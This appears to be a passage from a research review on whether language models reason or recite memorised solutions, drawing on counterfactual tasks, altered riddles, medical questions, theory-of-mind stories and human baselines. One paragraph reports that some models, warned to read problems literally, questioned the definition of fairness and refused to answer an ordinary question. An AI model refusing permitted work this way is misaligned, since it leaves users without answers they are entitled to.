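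Allowing more reasoning didn't remove the drop in accuracy. For GPT-OSS-20B, the drop was 3.1 points at low effort and about 4.4 at medium and high effort, and these differences were not significant. Replacing only some of the names often lowered accuracy more than replacing all of them. As the share of fictitious names and numbers rose, accuracy fell until about half were fictitious, then partly recovered. This suggests that models are also misled when a text says something untrue about people and places they know, since accuracy should have kept falling if the number of unfamiliar names were the only problem.

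## Does accuracy survive when the rules of the task change?

The disguises in the previous section did not change the rules of any task, so a model that recognised Blocksworld despite the random strings could solve it with the usual method. If the rules change, a model that recognises the task and uses the usual method will get a wrong answer.

In 2023, Wu and colleagues built a set of such tests for *Reasoning or Reciting?*. The tests keep the task *f* but change the conditions *w*, whereas a test with fresh items changes only the input *x*. If the two versions of a task are equally hard, a drop in accuracy under the changed conditions means that the model's method depends on the usual ones.

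### The same procedure with a different answer

To add 27 and 34 in base 10, you first add 7 and 4 to get eleven, which is one ten and 1 left over, so you write 1 and carry 1. Then 2 + 3 + 1 = 6, and the answer is 61. In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8, and each column is worth nine times the one to its right. The 7 and 4 still make eleven, but that is one nine and 2 left over, so you write 2 and carry 1, and the answer is 62. Column addition is *f*, the two written numbers are *x*, and the base is *w*.

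A model that wrongly answers 61 to a base-9 addition problem may be bad at carrying in base 9, or it may not have understood the instruction to use it. Wu and colleagues therefore added a comprehension check, an easy question whose answer also depends on the new rule. For base 9, they asked which number follows a given one. The number after 18 is 20, because base 9 has no digit 9, but a model still counting in base 10 will answer 19. Half of the 200 questions required a carry like this. The other half used numbers ending in 0, which require no carry, so that a model couldn't pass by always carrying.

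### What GPT-4 could do in 2023

The table gives GPT-4's accuracy on all eleven tasks. The prompt asked it to think step by step on every task except writing programs. Where a task was altered in several ways, the table gives a range. GPT-4 is long out of date, so these figures are only of historical interest.

| Task | What changed | Usual rules | Altered rules | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
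| Two-digit addition | Base 8, 9, 11 or 16 | 98.2% | 38.6–74.0% | 90–100% |
| Predicting a program's output | List positions start at 1, not 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Writing programs | List positions start at 1, not 0 | 82.5% | 40.5% | Same check |
| Finding the main subject and verb | Word order | 76% | 66–70% | 95–100% |
| Logical deduction | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |
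| Locating objects in a room | Compass directions | 98% | 9–71% | 100% |
| Drawing objects with code | Upside down or rotated | 86% | 47–52% | 87–99% |
| Guitar chords | Tuning of the strings | 42.5% | 10.0–25.8% | 100% |
| Notes of famous tunes | Key | 64.3% | 44.9% | 94.3% |
| Judging whether chess openings are legal | Knights and bishops trade places | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
| The card game SET | One rule reversed | 100% | 61% | 96% |

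The addition test had 1,000 sums in each base.

| GPT-4's accuracy | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering directly | 82.3% | 23.4% | 100% | 38.4% | 63.0% |
| Step by step | 60.2% | 38.6% | 98.2% | 56.5% | 74.0% |
| Step by step, after 16 worked examples | 99.9% | 88.4% | 99.9% | 86.9% | 88.7% |

Wu and colleagues chose the sums in the unusual bases so that adding them as if they were in base 10 always gave the wrong answer. As a side effect, every sum in bases 8 and 9 involved carrying, while about a quarter of random two-digit sums in base 10 don't. This made the altered sums a little harder, but it can't explain much of the gap, since when GPT-4 answered directly, it got every base-10 sum right, including those with carrying.

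The worked examples raised accuracy in base 9 by about 50 points. Wu and colleagues doubt that more examples would close the gap, because the gains were levelling off. That isn't so clear, since going from 8 examples to 16 in base 11 still added 7 points. Sixteen sums can't contain the answers to a thousand others, so GPT-4 must have known most of the procedure already or picked it up from the examples. Its base 9 score without them greatly understated what it could do.

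For the programming tasks, Wu and colleagues invented ThonPy, which is Python with list positions that start at 1. Item 4 of the string "qrstu" is *u* in Python and *t* in ThonPy. GPT-4's accuracy at predicting the output of programs fell by almost 49 percentage points on the 113 test cases where the difference matters. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 54.0% to 10.6%, but GPT-3.5 passed only 25.9% of the comprehension checks, so its drop is weak evidence of how well it could run a program under a rule it had understood.

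Even a score of 90.9% on the check is low enough that GPT-4 may have been able to trace ThonPy programs but failed through frequent small lapses. If it reverted to Python's rule in 9.1% of lookups, independently each time, it would get a program with eleven lookups right only about a third as often as usual. That is roughly the drop that Wu and colleagues found, and a loop over a short list can easily need eleven lookups. Repeated attempts at the same problem would help to distinguish lapses from a lasting inability. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) uses 32 attempts at every problem in base 7 and base 10.

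In the chess task, the model had to judge whether a four-move opening was legal after the knights and bishops had swapped starting squares. For example, a knight can normally move to f3 on White's first move, but not from a bishop's starting square. Half of the 400 openings were legal only in ordinary chess and half only after the swap, so guessing would score 50%. GPT-4 scored 53.6%, although it could name every piece's new starting square.

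GPT-4 scored far higher than a model that ignored the swap would have. Because the swap reverses the right answers, a model that kept to the ordinary rules with GPT-4's ordinary accuracy would have scored about 12%. GPT-4 may have applied the new rules about half the time, or it may have guessed.

The drawing task, which asked GPT-4 to rotate objects, helps distinguish ignoring a rule from applying it badly. For objects with a right way up, such as a house, accuracy fell from 93.1% to between 21.3% and 44.0%. For objects without one, where a drawing that GPT-4 had failed to rotate could still pass, accuracy fell less, from 76.2% to between 58.0% and 69.8%. Most of the loss therefore came from not rotating the object, and a smaller part from drawing it worse.

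### Common rules, rare rules and written steps

Programmers often use bases 8 and 16, while hardly anyone uses 9 or 11. GPT-4 answered 82.3% of the sums correctly in base 8 but only 23.4% in base 9, even though 9 is closer to 10. Adding in base 9 doesn't seem inherently harder than adding in base 8, so this comparison is better evidence that familiarity affects accuracy than the one with base 10. GPT-4 also did better with drop-D, a popular alternative guitar tuning, than with the other retunings. On the compass task, it was most accurate when north and south were swapped, perhaps because the vertical axis points up in some graphics software and down in others.

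Asking models to write out their steps usually helped. The largest gain was in SET, where accuracy under the altered rule rose from 21% to 61%. But it lowered GPT-4's accuracy by 22 points in base 8, and from 39.8% to 20.4% on ukulele chords in the normal tuning. Wu and colleagues suggest that the prompt may have made the model overthink an easy task, or that the model had memorised answers without knowing how to derive them. Memorisation is at least possible in base 8, which has only 3,136 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers.

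Models that did well under the usual rules mostly did well under the altered ones too, and making a task harder lowered both scores. Wu and colleagues conclude that ordinary benchmarks are still useful. A benchmark can rank models correctly and still overstate how far their skill extends. However, they compared only four models, and the pattern had exceptions. GPT-4 scored highest on the compass task under the usual directions, but PaLM-2, a Google model, beat it under all six altered ones.

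### Swapped operators in newer models

*On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reused the addition problems with GPT-5 and other newer models. In one test, models had to label the parts of each problem by their role in cause and effect, and GPT-5 scored between 82 and 88 out of 100. That is a different skill from adding, so the score can't be compared with GPT-4's.

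Programming allows a closer comparison. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models short programs in a simplified version of C, along with formal rules for what each symbol does, and asked for the final value of every variable. In one condition, pairs of operators exchanged meanings, so that + subtracted and − added. In another, unfamiliar symbols from an ancient Caucasian alphabet replaced the operators, like the meaningless words in the previous section. The last column repeats the swap with the rules written in a second formal notation.

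| Model | Usual meanings | Swapped meanings | Unfamiliar symbols | Swapped, second notation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, step by step | 78% | 2% | 38% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, step by step | 75% | 3% | 56% | 2% |
| QwQ 32B | 98% | 71% | 82% | 7% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 41% | 84% | 63% |
| GPT-5-mini | 99% | 79% | 94% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 97% | 94% | 98% |

Every model here except Gemini lost more accuracy from the swap than from the unfamiliar symbols. If the only difficulty were looking up each meaning, the unfamiliar symbols should have been at least as hard. The familiar meaning of + seems to have interfered.

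Written steps didn't fix this in the older models. They raised Llama's accuracy from 29% to 75% with the usual meanings, but it stayed at 3% or 4% with swapped meanings. The steps apparently helped Llama run the program but not use the new rules. The four reasoning models at the bottom of the table did much better.

Thimmaiah and colleagues also ran a comprehension check, in which models matched formal rules to plain descriptions. Most models were almost perfect, so the researchers attributed the later failures to models not following rules they could read. This check is weaker than the one for base 9, because a model can pick the right description from a list of five without using the rule. QwQ's results also weaken the conclusion, because its accuracy under the swap was 71% with one notation and 7% with the other, even though the operators changed in the same way.

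The swap lowered Gemini's accuracy slightly on short programs, which have a median of 19 lines and take about 20 steps to run, and more on larger ones. On programs of about 106 lines and 180 steps, which a language model had translated from contest solutions, accuracy fell from 94% to 85%. On tangled, randomly generated programs of about 794 lines and 190 steps, it fell from 69% to 26%.

Gemini lost 3 points over 20 steps. If it lapsed into the old meanings at a constant rate per step, it would lose about a quarter of its accuracy over 180 or 190 steps. It lost a tenth on the translated programs and more than 60% on the random ones, so the number of steps alone doesn't explain the losses. Lapses seem to become more common when the model has more to keep track of, which is also when it makes the most mistakes under the usual rules.

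For the best models of 2025, the gap had nearly closed on short programs but remained wide on complicated ones. Small models showed a wide gap even on easier material. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports that when problems came with rules that contradicted the facts, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model fell from 74.8% to 41.2%, and that of a 3-billion-parameter model fell from 64.2% to 36.0%. It concludes that such models consistently recite what they have memorised. That is too strong, because both models still got more than a third of the answers right.

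### Unfamiliar programming languages

A tester can choose a language that few people use instead of altering one rule of a familiar language. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) gave GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and three other models 80 programming problems to solve in five esoteric languages, which people invented mostly as jokes or puzzles. For example, Brainfuck has only eight commands, and Whitespace programs consist entirely of spaces, tabs and line breaks. The models received full documentation.

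The top models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. The best result in any of the five esoteric languages was nine out of 80, by GPT-5.4 in Befunge-98, where commands lie on a grid and the program can run in any direction across it. GPT-5.4 needed up to five rounds of error messages to reach that score. No model solved a problem outside the easiest 20 in any of the esoteric languages.

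Sharma and Chopra attribute this drop mainly to a lack of training data. They count 684,596 public code repositories on GitHub for Python, 2,028 for Brainfuck, 125 for Whitespace, 86 for Befunge-98 and 11 for Shakespeare, a language whose programs look like plays. But their results don't follow that order. Befunge-98 is rarer than Whitespace, yet models got the best score of all in Befunge-98 and solved nothing in Whitespace. They did slightly better even in Shakespeare than in Whitespace.

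The design of the languages probably matters at least as much. Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that the languages are deliberately hard, and a programmer fluent in Python would also struggle to write a sorting routine with eight commands. ThonPy and the swapped operators are better tests of familiarity because they change little else. Still, *EsoLang-Bench* shows that knowing an algorithm and having the manual was far from enough for these models to write a working program directly.

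### Is skill under the usual rules a real skill?

Someone who can add only in base 10 can still do almost all the adding that anyone needs. Wu and colleagues agree that task-specific reasoning isn't necessarily bad and that a model which works only under the usual conditions would still be useful. They use base 9 mainly to measure how general a model's method is. They answer the complaint that a model will obviously do best under the conditions it has seen most by arguing that an ideal learner would form a general concept of addition and apply it in any base.

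The objection is stronger than this reply suggests, because GPT-4 was not just recalling memorised sums in base 10. It added four-digit numbers with 83.4% accuracy, and there are 81 million ordered pairs of such numbers. In base 9, its accuracy was 14.6%. Wu and colleagues interpret the slow decline in base-10 accuracy on longer numbers as a sign of memorisation, but a well-practised procedure would produce the same pattern. GPT-4 seems to have had a procedure that worked well on new numbers but badly in new bases. This is a real but limited competence, and how much the limit matters depends on whether users will need to go beyond it.

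Some altered tasks also need an extra step. A musician asked for the third note of a tune in an unusual key may recall the note in the familiar key and then transpose it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this step makes the altered task harder, but add that relying on it may be a sign of overfitting to the familiar key. However, this method works in every key, so a solver that can use it reliably has a general procedure, even if it is slower.

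*Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) describes how coding agents, which are models that can run programs and see the results, handle esoteric languages. The strongest agents used a familiar language to write programs that generated the unfamiliar code, then tested and corrected the output. They did worse in Brainfuck and Befunge-98 when the researchers banned these generators. Written advice about the strategy hardly helped other agents. Ready-made helper code helped the mid-performing agents but not the weakest.

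An agent has to get the rules of Brainfuck right to write a working generator, so its success is evidence of programming competence even if it can't write long Brainfuck programs by hand. To test whether it can write them by hand, a tester has to forbid generators, just as Wu and colleagues told models not to use rotation commands in the drawing task.

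## What happens when a well-known problem is altered so that its usual answer is wrong?

A prompt that asks for a sum in base 9 announces that the rules have changed. A tester can also change one detail of a well-known problem without announcing it, like the edit that turned "every day" into "every week" in the bakery problem. The usual answer is then wrong, and only the altered detail warns the solver. Psychologists have used similar problems since the 1940s to study the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar solution comes to mind first and blocks a better one. (*Einstellung* here means a mental set.)

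### Water jars and smothered mates

The psychologist Abraham Luchins asked people to measure out water using jars of different sizes. With jars that hold 21, 127 and 3 units, for example, you can get 100 by filling the largest, then pouring off 21 once and 3 twice. Participants first solved five problems that could all be solved by the same method. That method also worked on the next two problems, but over 80% of participants missed a much shorter one. Only the short method worked on the final problem, and 64% failed to solve it. In a control group that skipped the first five problems, only 5% failed.

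In *Inflexibility of experts*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) showed chess players with years of experience a position with two ways to force checkmate and asked them to find the shortest win. One was the smothered mate, a famous sequence that takes five moves in this position. The other was less familiar but took only three. A second version of the position had a bishop on a different square, which ruled out the smothered mate but not the three-move win. Experts who missed the shorter win in the first version then tried the second, while weaker players tried only the second. Another experiment used the same design with other problems and asked for the best move.

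The table shows how many players found the better solution. One standard deviation in skill is 200 rating points.

| Players (average rating in the first experiment) | Familiar solution | Smothered-mate problem | Average of four other problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters (2554) | Available | 100% | 92%, grouped with international masters |
| International masters (2443) | Available | 50% | 92%, grouped with grandmasters |
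| Masters (2305) | Available | 18% | 69% |
| Candidate masters (2129) | Available | 0% | 35% |
| Class A (1895) | Removed | 63% | 91% |
| Class B (1677) | Removed | 13% | 66% |
| Class C (1506) | Removed | 0% | 47% |

With a familiar solution on the board, masters did about as well as Class B players did without one, and candidate masters did no better than Class C players. The familiar solution therefore lowered these experts' performance by about three standard deviations of skill. The four other problems are better evidence for this figure, because the smothered-mate groups had only 6 to 11 players each and two groups were tied at zero. The strongest players' performance fell the least. Experts of every level solved a fifth, easier problem, so the effect depends on how hard the better solution is for the player.

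The players thought aloud, and in the first experiment they all noticed the smothered mate before anything else. They then looked for a shorter win, and those who failed searched for about as long as those who succeeded, typically 7 to 10 seconds. Bilalić and colleagues suggest that the strongest players knew the rarer pattern well enough to retrieve it in that time. Other experts predicted that 59% of candidate masters would find the three-move win, but none did.

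### What a wrong answer reveals

When a well-known problem is altered so that its usual answer is wrong, as in the edited bakery problem, a solver that still gives the usual answer can show that it relied on recall.

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Recitation over Reasoning*. Two cars set off at the same time from cities 300 km apart and drive towards each other, one at 60 km/h and the other at 70 km/h. How many hours will they take to meet? The gap between them shrinks by 130 km every hour, so they meet after 300/130 hours, or about 2.3 hours.

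In the altered version, the cars drive away from each other, so the gap after *t* hours is 300 + 130*t* and they never meet. A solver who answers "2.3 hours" has used the familiar method and ignored the change. An answer of "30 hours" would suggest the familiar method for a faster car chasing a slower one, since 300/(70 − 60) = 30. We could infer little from an answer of 4 hours, which fits neither method.

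In altered riddles, as in Luchins's final problem, the familiar solution fails. In the chess problems, the familiar solution still won the game, and once it no longer worked, every expert who had missed the better solution found it. A model that says the cars meet after 2.3 hours is therefore making a mistake that the chess experts did not make. However, a chess player can see why a checkmate fails by checking it, while a solver has to reread the question to see that 2.3 hours is wrong.

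### Altered riddles in RoR-Bench

The car problem comes from RoR-Bench, a Chinese benchmark of 158 pairs of text problems and 57 pairs of problems with images. Seventeen people collected puzzles from the internet, mostly brain teasers and reasoning puzzles for children. They changed each puzzle so that it looked almost the same but needed a completely different solution. They weren't allowed to change only the numbers, because models handle new numbers well. Reviewers checked every pair for errors and ambiguity.

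Yan and colleagues gave 23 models each text problem five times and used GPT-4o to mark the answers. They repeated the test with a warning that the problems contained no mistakes and should be read literally. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Originals | Altered | Originals, with warning | Altered, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 86.1% | 29.9% | 86.2% | 41.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5% | 22.7% | 86.1% | 26.3% |
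| GPT-4.5 | 80.9% | 26.6% | 79.0% | 37.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 81.9% | 20.9% | 44.4% | 31.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 26.8% | 72.4% | 35.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 35.3% | 13.2% | 36.2% | 13.5% |

Without the warning, the average drop was 52 points. Stronger models solved more of the altered problems, but the familiar solution affected them no less than it affected weaker models, whereas the strongest chess players were less affected. o1's score on the altered problems was 35% of its score on the originals, compared with 26% for DeepSeek-R1 and 37% for the small Qwen model. Longer reasoning made little difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 26.8% of the altered problems without it and 25.1% with it.

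Each altered problem has its original as a control, but the comparison is biased in favour of the originals. Yan and colleagues chose originals that leading models could already solve, which inflates the drop much as the strictness filter did in GSM-SEM. An altered problem can also be harder than its original because it needs a new solution. Neither effect seems large enough to explain a fall from 86% to 30% on problems this simple, but scores from people who didn't know the originals would have helped to settle this.

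Yan and colleagues conclude that the models recite solutions instead of reasoning. But their main results only show how many answers were right or wrong. If they had also counted how many wrong answers matched the original answers, they could have used the design's chief advantage, which is that it can separate recitation from other mistakes.

The models did worst on 32 altered text problems that had no solution. o1 had the best score, 13.8%, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 3.1%. Test questions nearly always have answers, so these failures may come more from a general tendency to give an answer than from familiarity with particular puzzles. That tendency explains only a little of the overall result, since o1 solved only about 34% of the other altered problems.

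The image problems, many based on famous optical illusions, show more clearly how recognition can hurt performance. GPT-4.5 scored 91.2% on the originals and 17.9% on the altered versions, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 63.2% and 38.2%. Yan and colleagues found that several OpenAI models, including GPT-4.5, were much more likely to name the illusion in their answers, which helped on the originals but not on the altered versions.

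The newest models in the study date from early 2025, so the scores say little about those of late 2026.

### Could the model have taken the edit for a slip?

People often mistype questions, so when a famous puzzle arrives with one odd word, it can be sensible to answer the question the sender probably meant. The altered car problem gives an extra reason to do this, because someone who asks how many hours the cars will take to meet seems to assume that they will. The wording can also be ambiguous. The Chinese original clearly says that the cars drive apart, but the English translation says that they travel "in the opposite directions", which is also true of cars driving towards each other. Yan and colleagues report that o1 failed the English version too, but this ambiguity makes the failure weak evidence of recitation.

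If models had noticed the edits and corrected them as slips, a warning that the problems contained no mistakes should have restored most of their accuracy. On average, the warning raised scores on the altered problems by only 5 points. It also lowered scores on the originals by 3 points, because some models became too literal. Asked whether a game was fair, for example, they questioned the definition of fairness and refused to answer. With the warning, Gemini 2.0 Pro's drop between the original and altered problems shrank from 61 points to 12.5, but mostly because it did much worse on the originals. A tester who gives a warning should therefore give it with both versions.

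Yan and colleagues also showed nine of the models the original problem and its solution before the altered one, which makes the change easier to notice and harder to mistake for a typing error. This raised accuracy on the altered problems by 5 points on average, or by 12.5 points when the warning was included too. Showing five examples of other altered problems with their solutions raised accuracy by 10 points. The best result was o1's 49.4%, with both the original and the warning, which was still 37 points below its score on the original problems.

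For o1, the warning alone recovered about a fifth of the drop, and the warning with the original recovered about a third. These shares only roughly indicate how much of the drop came from charitable reading, because a warning may also help a model that hadn't read carefully, and a model may keep correcting supposed slips despite the warning. The model's written answer can be more informative. If the answer includes "I assume you meant towards each other", the model has detected the edit, and a tester should count that answer separately from one that never mentions the edit. For a real user, it would often be best to point out the odd word and answer both versions.

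### Medical questions with a misleading cue

The same kind of error would matter more in medicine, where an unusual patient can look like a typical one. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) introduces mARC-QA, a set of 100 multiple-choice questions designed to produce the Einstellung effect by pairing familiar cues with facts that make the usual response wrong. In exam questions, patients who take a drug that prevents blood clots often have a bleed in the brain. One mARC-QA question describes a patient taking such a drug but also states that the patient has no brain, so a brain bleed is impossible.

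Five physicians averaged 66%, while the best models, including DeepSeek-R1 and o1, scored between 48% and 52%. Some of the models' mistakes were bizarre. Asked about a blood pressure reading from an amputated limb, o1 recommended measuring the pressure again on the forehead and claimed that special cuffs exist for this.

Unlike RoR-Bench, mARC-QA has no unaltered versions of its questions. Kim and colleagues instead compared the scores with those on a standard set of clinical questions. The models did much better on the standard set, but its questions differ in many other ways. For example, more than half of the mARC-QA questions offer the option of seeking more information, which is uncommon in ordinary medical tests. The lower scores on mARC-QA could therefore come from harder questions or an unfamiliar format. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet validated the test as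 a measure of the Einstellung effect.

Their results also suggest that the questions mislead people and models differently. The physicians averaged 36% on the 20 questions that most of them got wrong and 73% on the rest. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 51% on the same 20 questions, almost the same as its overall score.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MedEinst*, tested newer models with matched controls. They took patient descriptions and had a language model replace the evidence that distinguished the correct diagnosis from its closest rival, so that the rival became correct. This produced 5,383 pairs of original and altered cases. They recorded how often a model that had diagnosed the original correctly gave the same diagnosis for the altered case. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures.

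| Model | Originals diagnosed correctly | Of these, altered case diagnosed correctly | Old diagnosis repeated | Some other diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 29% | 52% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 20% | 61% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1% | 29% | 43% | 28% |

The old diagnosis was the most common response for all three models, so most of their mistakes were the kind expected from the design. Because a patient's symptoms have no famous wording to restore, the models are less likely to have treated the edits as errors. Chen and colleagues also report that GPT-5 completely ignored the key symptom in more than 35% of its mistakes.

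It is less clear that familiarity was the cause. Chen and colleagues chose patients for whom the source data gave the two leading diagnoses almost equal probability, so the original diagnosis wasn't clearly the more familiar one. The models scored only around 50% on the originals, so many of those cases were probably ambiguous too. The models may have repeated a diagnosis because the unedited symptoms still pointed to it. Physicians approved 96% of a sample of the pairs, but approving a labelled diagnosis is easier than making one. Asking physicians to diagnose both versions without the labels would show whether the edits were decisive.

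### Altered stories about false beliefs

The best-known dispute about altered problems concerns theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what other people know, believe and want. Psychologists often test it in children with stories about false beliefs. In one story, a bag full of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". Sam has never seen the bag before and can't see inside, but she reads the label. A child with a theory of mind should realise that Sam will expect chocolate.

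In February 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 solved stories about characters with false beliefs about as well as nine-year-olds. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, responded the same month by altering two of the stories in eight ways. In one original story, Sam finds a bag whose label wrongly says it contains chocolate, and GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability that she would believe the label. The model still gave this answer a probability of 95% when the bag was transparent, 97% when a friend Sam trusted had told her what was in it, and 87% when Sam had filled the bag and written the label herself. In the other story, John puts a cat in a basket and Mark later moves it to a box. The model gave a 99% probability that Mark himself would think the cat was in the basket.

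Kosinski's unaltered stories, tested with the same model and method, served as controls. But eight altered versions of two stories are a small sample, and not all of them have a clear answer. In one, Sam can neither read the label nor see inside the bag, so she has no reason to expect either chocolate or popcorn. The errors also depended on the exact prompt Ullman used. When the transparent-bag story ended with "She loves eating", GPT-3.5 favoured popcorn, but an accidental extra space in the prompt made it favour chocolate again.

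Ullman argues that failures like these should outweigh a high average. If a machine gets a hundred small multiplications right but fails completely at 213 × 261, it hasn't learned to multiply. Kosinski (2023) replies in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, a revised version of the original study, that a few selected failures don't show how often a model fails, and that GPT-3.5 might just not understand transparency. Ullman's argument works against the claim that GPT-3.5 had a fully general procedure. But competence is a matter of degree, so Kosinski is right that one also needs to know how often the model fails.

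The revised study has 40 tasks, each with a false-belief story, three similar stories in which the character's belief is true, and reversed versions of all four. In the true-belief stories, for example, Sam looks inside the bag or hears from a cousin what it contains. A model that always answers as if the belief were false will fail these. A model solved a task only if it correctly answered all 16 questions about the eight stories.

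The GPT-3.5 model that Ullman had tested solved 90% of the tasks in the first study. Revising the stories lowered its score to 60%, and adding the true-belief stories lowered it to 20%. GPT-4's score fell only from 95% to 75%. Ullman was largely right about the older model, but GPT-4 could usually tell when a small change should alter a character's belief.

The scoring exaggerates the difference between the two models. If errors were independent, a model that answered 90% of the questions correctly would solve about 20% of the tasks, and one that answered 98% correctly would solve about 75%. Kosinski compares GPT-4 with six-year-olds but notes that studies of children usually use less strict scoring.

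The new battery did not explain why models had trouble with transparent containers. To find out, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the wording of stories about these containers step by step. They concluded that models often fail because they don't infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is inside. According to the review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), stating this explicitly removes many of the errors.

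In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) suggest that wrongly expecting a false belief when the container is transparent would indicate that a model had been explicitly trained on such tasks. But a model could make the same mistake because it missed the fact that Sam can see what is inside. Telling the model this explicitly doesn't fully separate the two explanations, because it both supplies the missing fact and makes the change to the problem harder to overlook. A better test would also ask the model what Sam can see. If it answers "popcorn" but still predicts that she expects chocolate, missing that fact can't be the reason for its mistake.

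A newer model's success on Ullman's own stories would be weak evidence of theory of mind, because the stories and their correct answers have been public since 2023. Ullman foresaw this and apologised to future researchers in a footnote.

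## Do people's scores fall under the same changes?

RoR-Bench included no scores from people, so it is hard to say how much the models' large drops count against them. A drop alone can't show that a model lacks a skill, because people who have the skill can lose accuracy too, as chess masters did with mirrored positions. With scores from both groups, a tester can subtract the human drop from the model's. If a model loses 15 points and competent people lose 12, only 3 points need an explanation specific to the model.

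### One puzzle in several disguises

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of discs of different sizes. The solver moves one disc at a time and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. Psychologists have written many isomorphs of it, puzzles with a different story but the same structure. In one family, three monsters hold three globes. In the "move" versions the monsters pass globes to each other, and in the "change" versions each monster keeps its globe but can shrink or expand it. The table translates a change version.

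| Tower of Hanoi | Monsters that change their globes |
|---|---|
| A disc | A monster |
| The peg the disc is on | The size of the monster's globe |
| Moving a disc to another peg | Changing the size of a globe |
| Only the smallest disc on a peg can move | If two globes are the same size, only the larger monster may change its globe |
| A disc can't go on top of a smaller one | A monster can't make its globe the same size as a larger monster's |

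With three discs, both puzzles have the same 27 possible arrangements and the same moves between them, so they are logically equivalent. People still took about twice as long to solve change versions as move versions. In 1985 Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon tested a wider range of versions and found that the hardest took up to 16 times as long to solve as the easiest, the original with discs and pegs.

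Familiarity with the puzzle can't be the whole explanation. Later work attributes much of the difference to memory load. A solver can see which disc is on top of a stack, but has to remember the rules about monsters and check each move against them. We should expect a purely competent solver to do equally well on an equivalent variant only if it has unlimited time and attention. Someone who needs two minutes for the easy version and half an hour for the hard one would fail the hard one under a ten-minute limit, even though they are only slower at it. A cap on the length of a model's written reasoning can have the same effect.

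People also don't immediately transfer what they have learned. In *A Study of Transfer Between Isomorphs of the Tower of Hanoi Problem* (2000), people who had just solved a move version of the puzzle gained nothing from it on their first change version. The benefit appeared gradually and was clear only on the third. A test with one change version per person would have shown no transfer.

### Believable conclusions

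Many people accept this invalid argument: *All pilots eat. Some people who eat play tennis. Therefore some pilots play tennis.* The conclusion doesn't follow, because the tennis players might not include any pilots. The mistake is much easier to see if "play tennis" becomes "are newborn babies", although the form is the same. People judge an argument partly by whether they believe its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. In a 1983 experiment, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time.

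In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) wrote new problems to avoid contamination and gave them to both people and five language models. Nearly 1,000 people in the United Kingdom each answered one problem from each of three tasks. The easiest task was to work out what follows from a premise such as "puddles are bigger than seas". People and models were both highly accurate on it, and neither did reliably worse when the right answer was absurd.

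The second task used syllogisms, arguments with two premises and a conclusion like the one about pilots. People and all five models were more accurate when logic and belief supported the same answer. The published statistics imply that when the two conflicted, accuracy fell from 75% to 44% for Chinchilla and from 92% to 50% for Flan-PaLM 2. Lampinen and colleagues describe the effects in people and models as similar. Syllogisms that were hard for people also tended to be hard for the models, even among problems of the same type.

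The third was the Wason selection task. Suppose four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. To test the rule, you have to turn over E and 7, but most people choose E and 4. Someone picking two cards at random would be right one time in six, or 17%. For a typical arbitrary rule, the statistics imply that the slowest 15% of participants were right about 16% of the time and everyone else about 8%. With realistic rules, such as one about showing a passport, the figures were 38% and 12%. The models generally did better than the people.

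Despite their 8% success rate, these adults can probably reason about rules, but their skill is limited and depends on the content. That is also the fairest reading of the models' results. The similarity doesn't show that people and models reason in the same way, though. The models may have copied human mistakes from their training text, or both may have adapted to a world in which believable conclusions are usually true. Their errors also differed on the Wason task, where people often chose the two cards that the rule mentions and the models did so less often.

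*Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 newer models, but no people, on six sets of logic problems. One was CounterLogic, a new benchmark in which half the conclusions contradict common knowledge. The models averaged 72% when the conclusion agreed with common knowledge and 58% when it didn't. The table shows the two sets in which the researchers themselves controlled whether the conclusion agreed with common knowledge. All the arguments counted here are valid, so accuracy is the share that a model accepted. The averages are calculated from the published scores.

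| Model | Syllogisms, true conclusion | Syllogisms, false conclusion | CounterLogic, true conclusion | CounterLogic, false conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 87.9% | 28.0% | 64.2% | 56.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95.8% | 65.9% | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4o | 97.4% | 76.1% | 64.8% | 58.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 70B (reasoning) | 98.6% | 97.6% | 86.6% | 82.7% |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 89.7% | 89.7% | 83.3% | 81.2% |
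| Average of all 11 | 95.7% | 68.5% | 75.6% | 71.3% |

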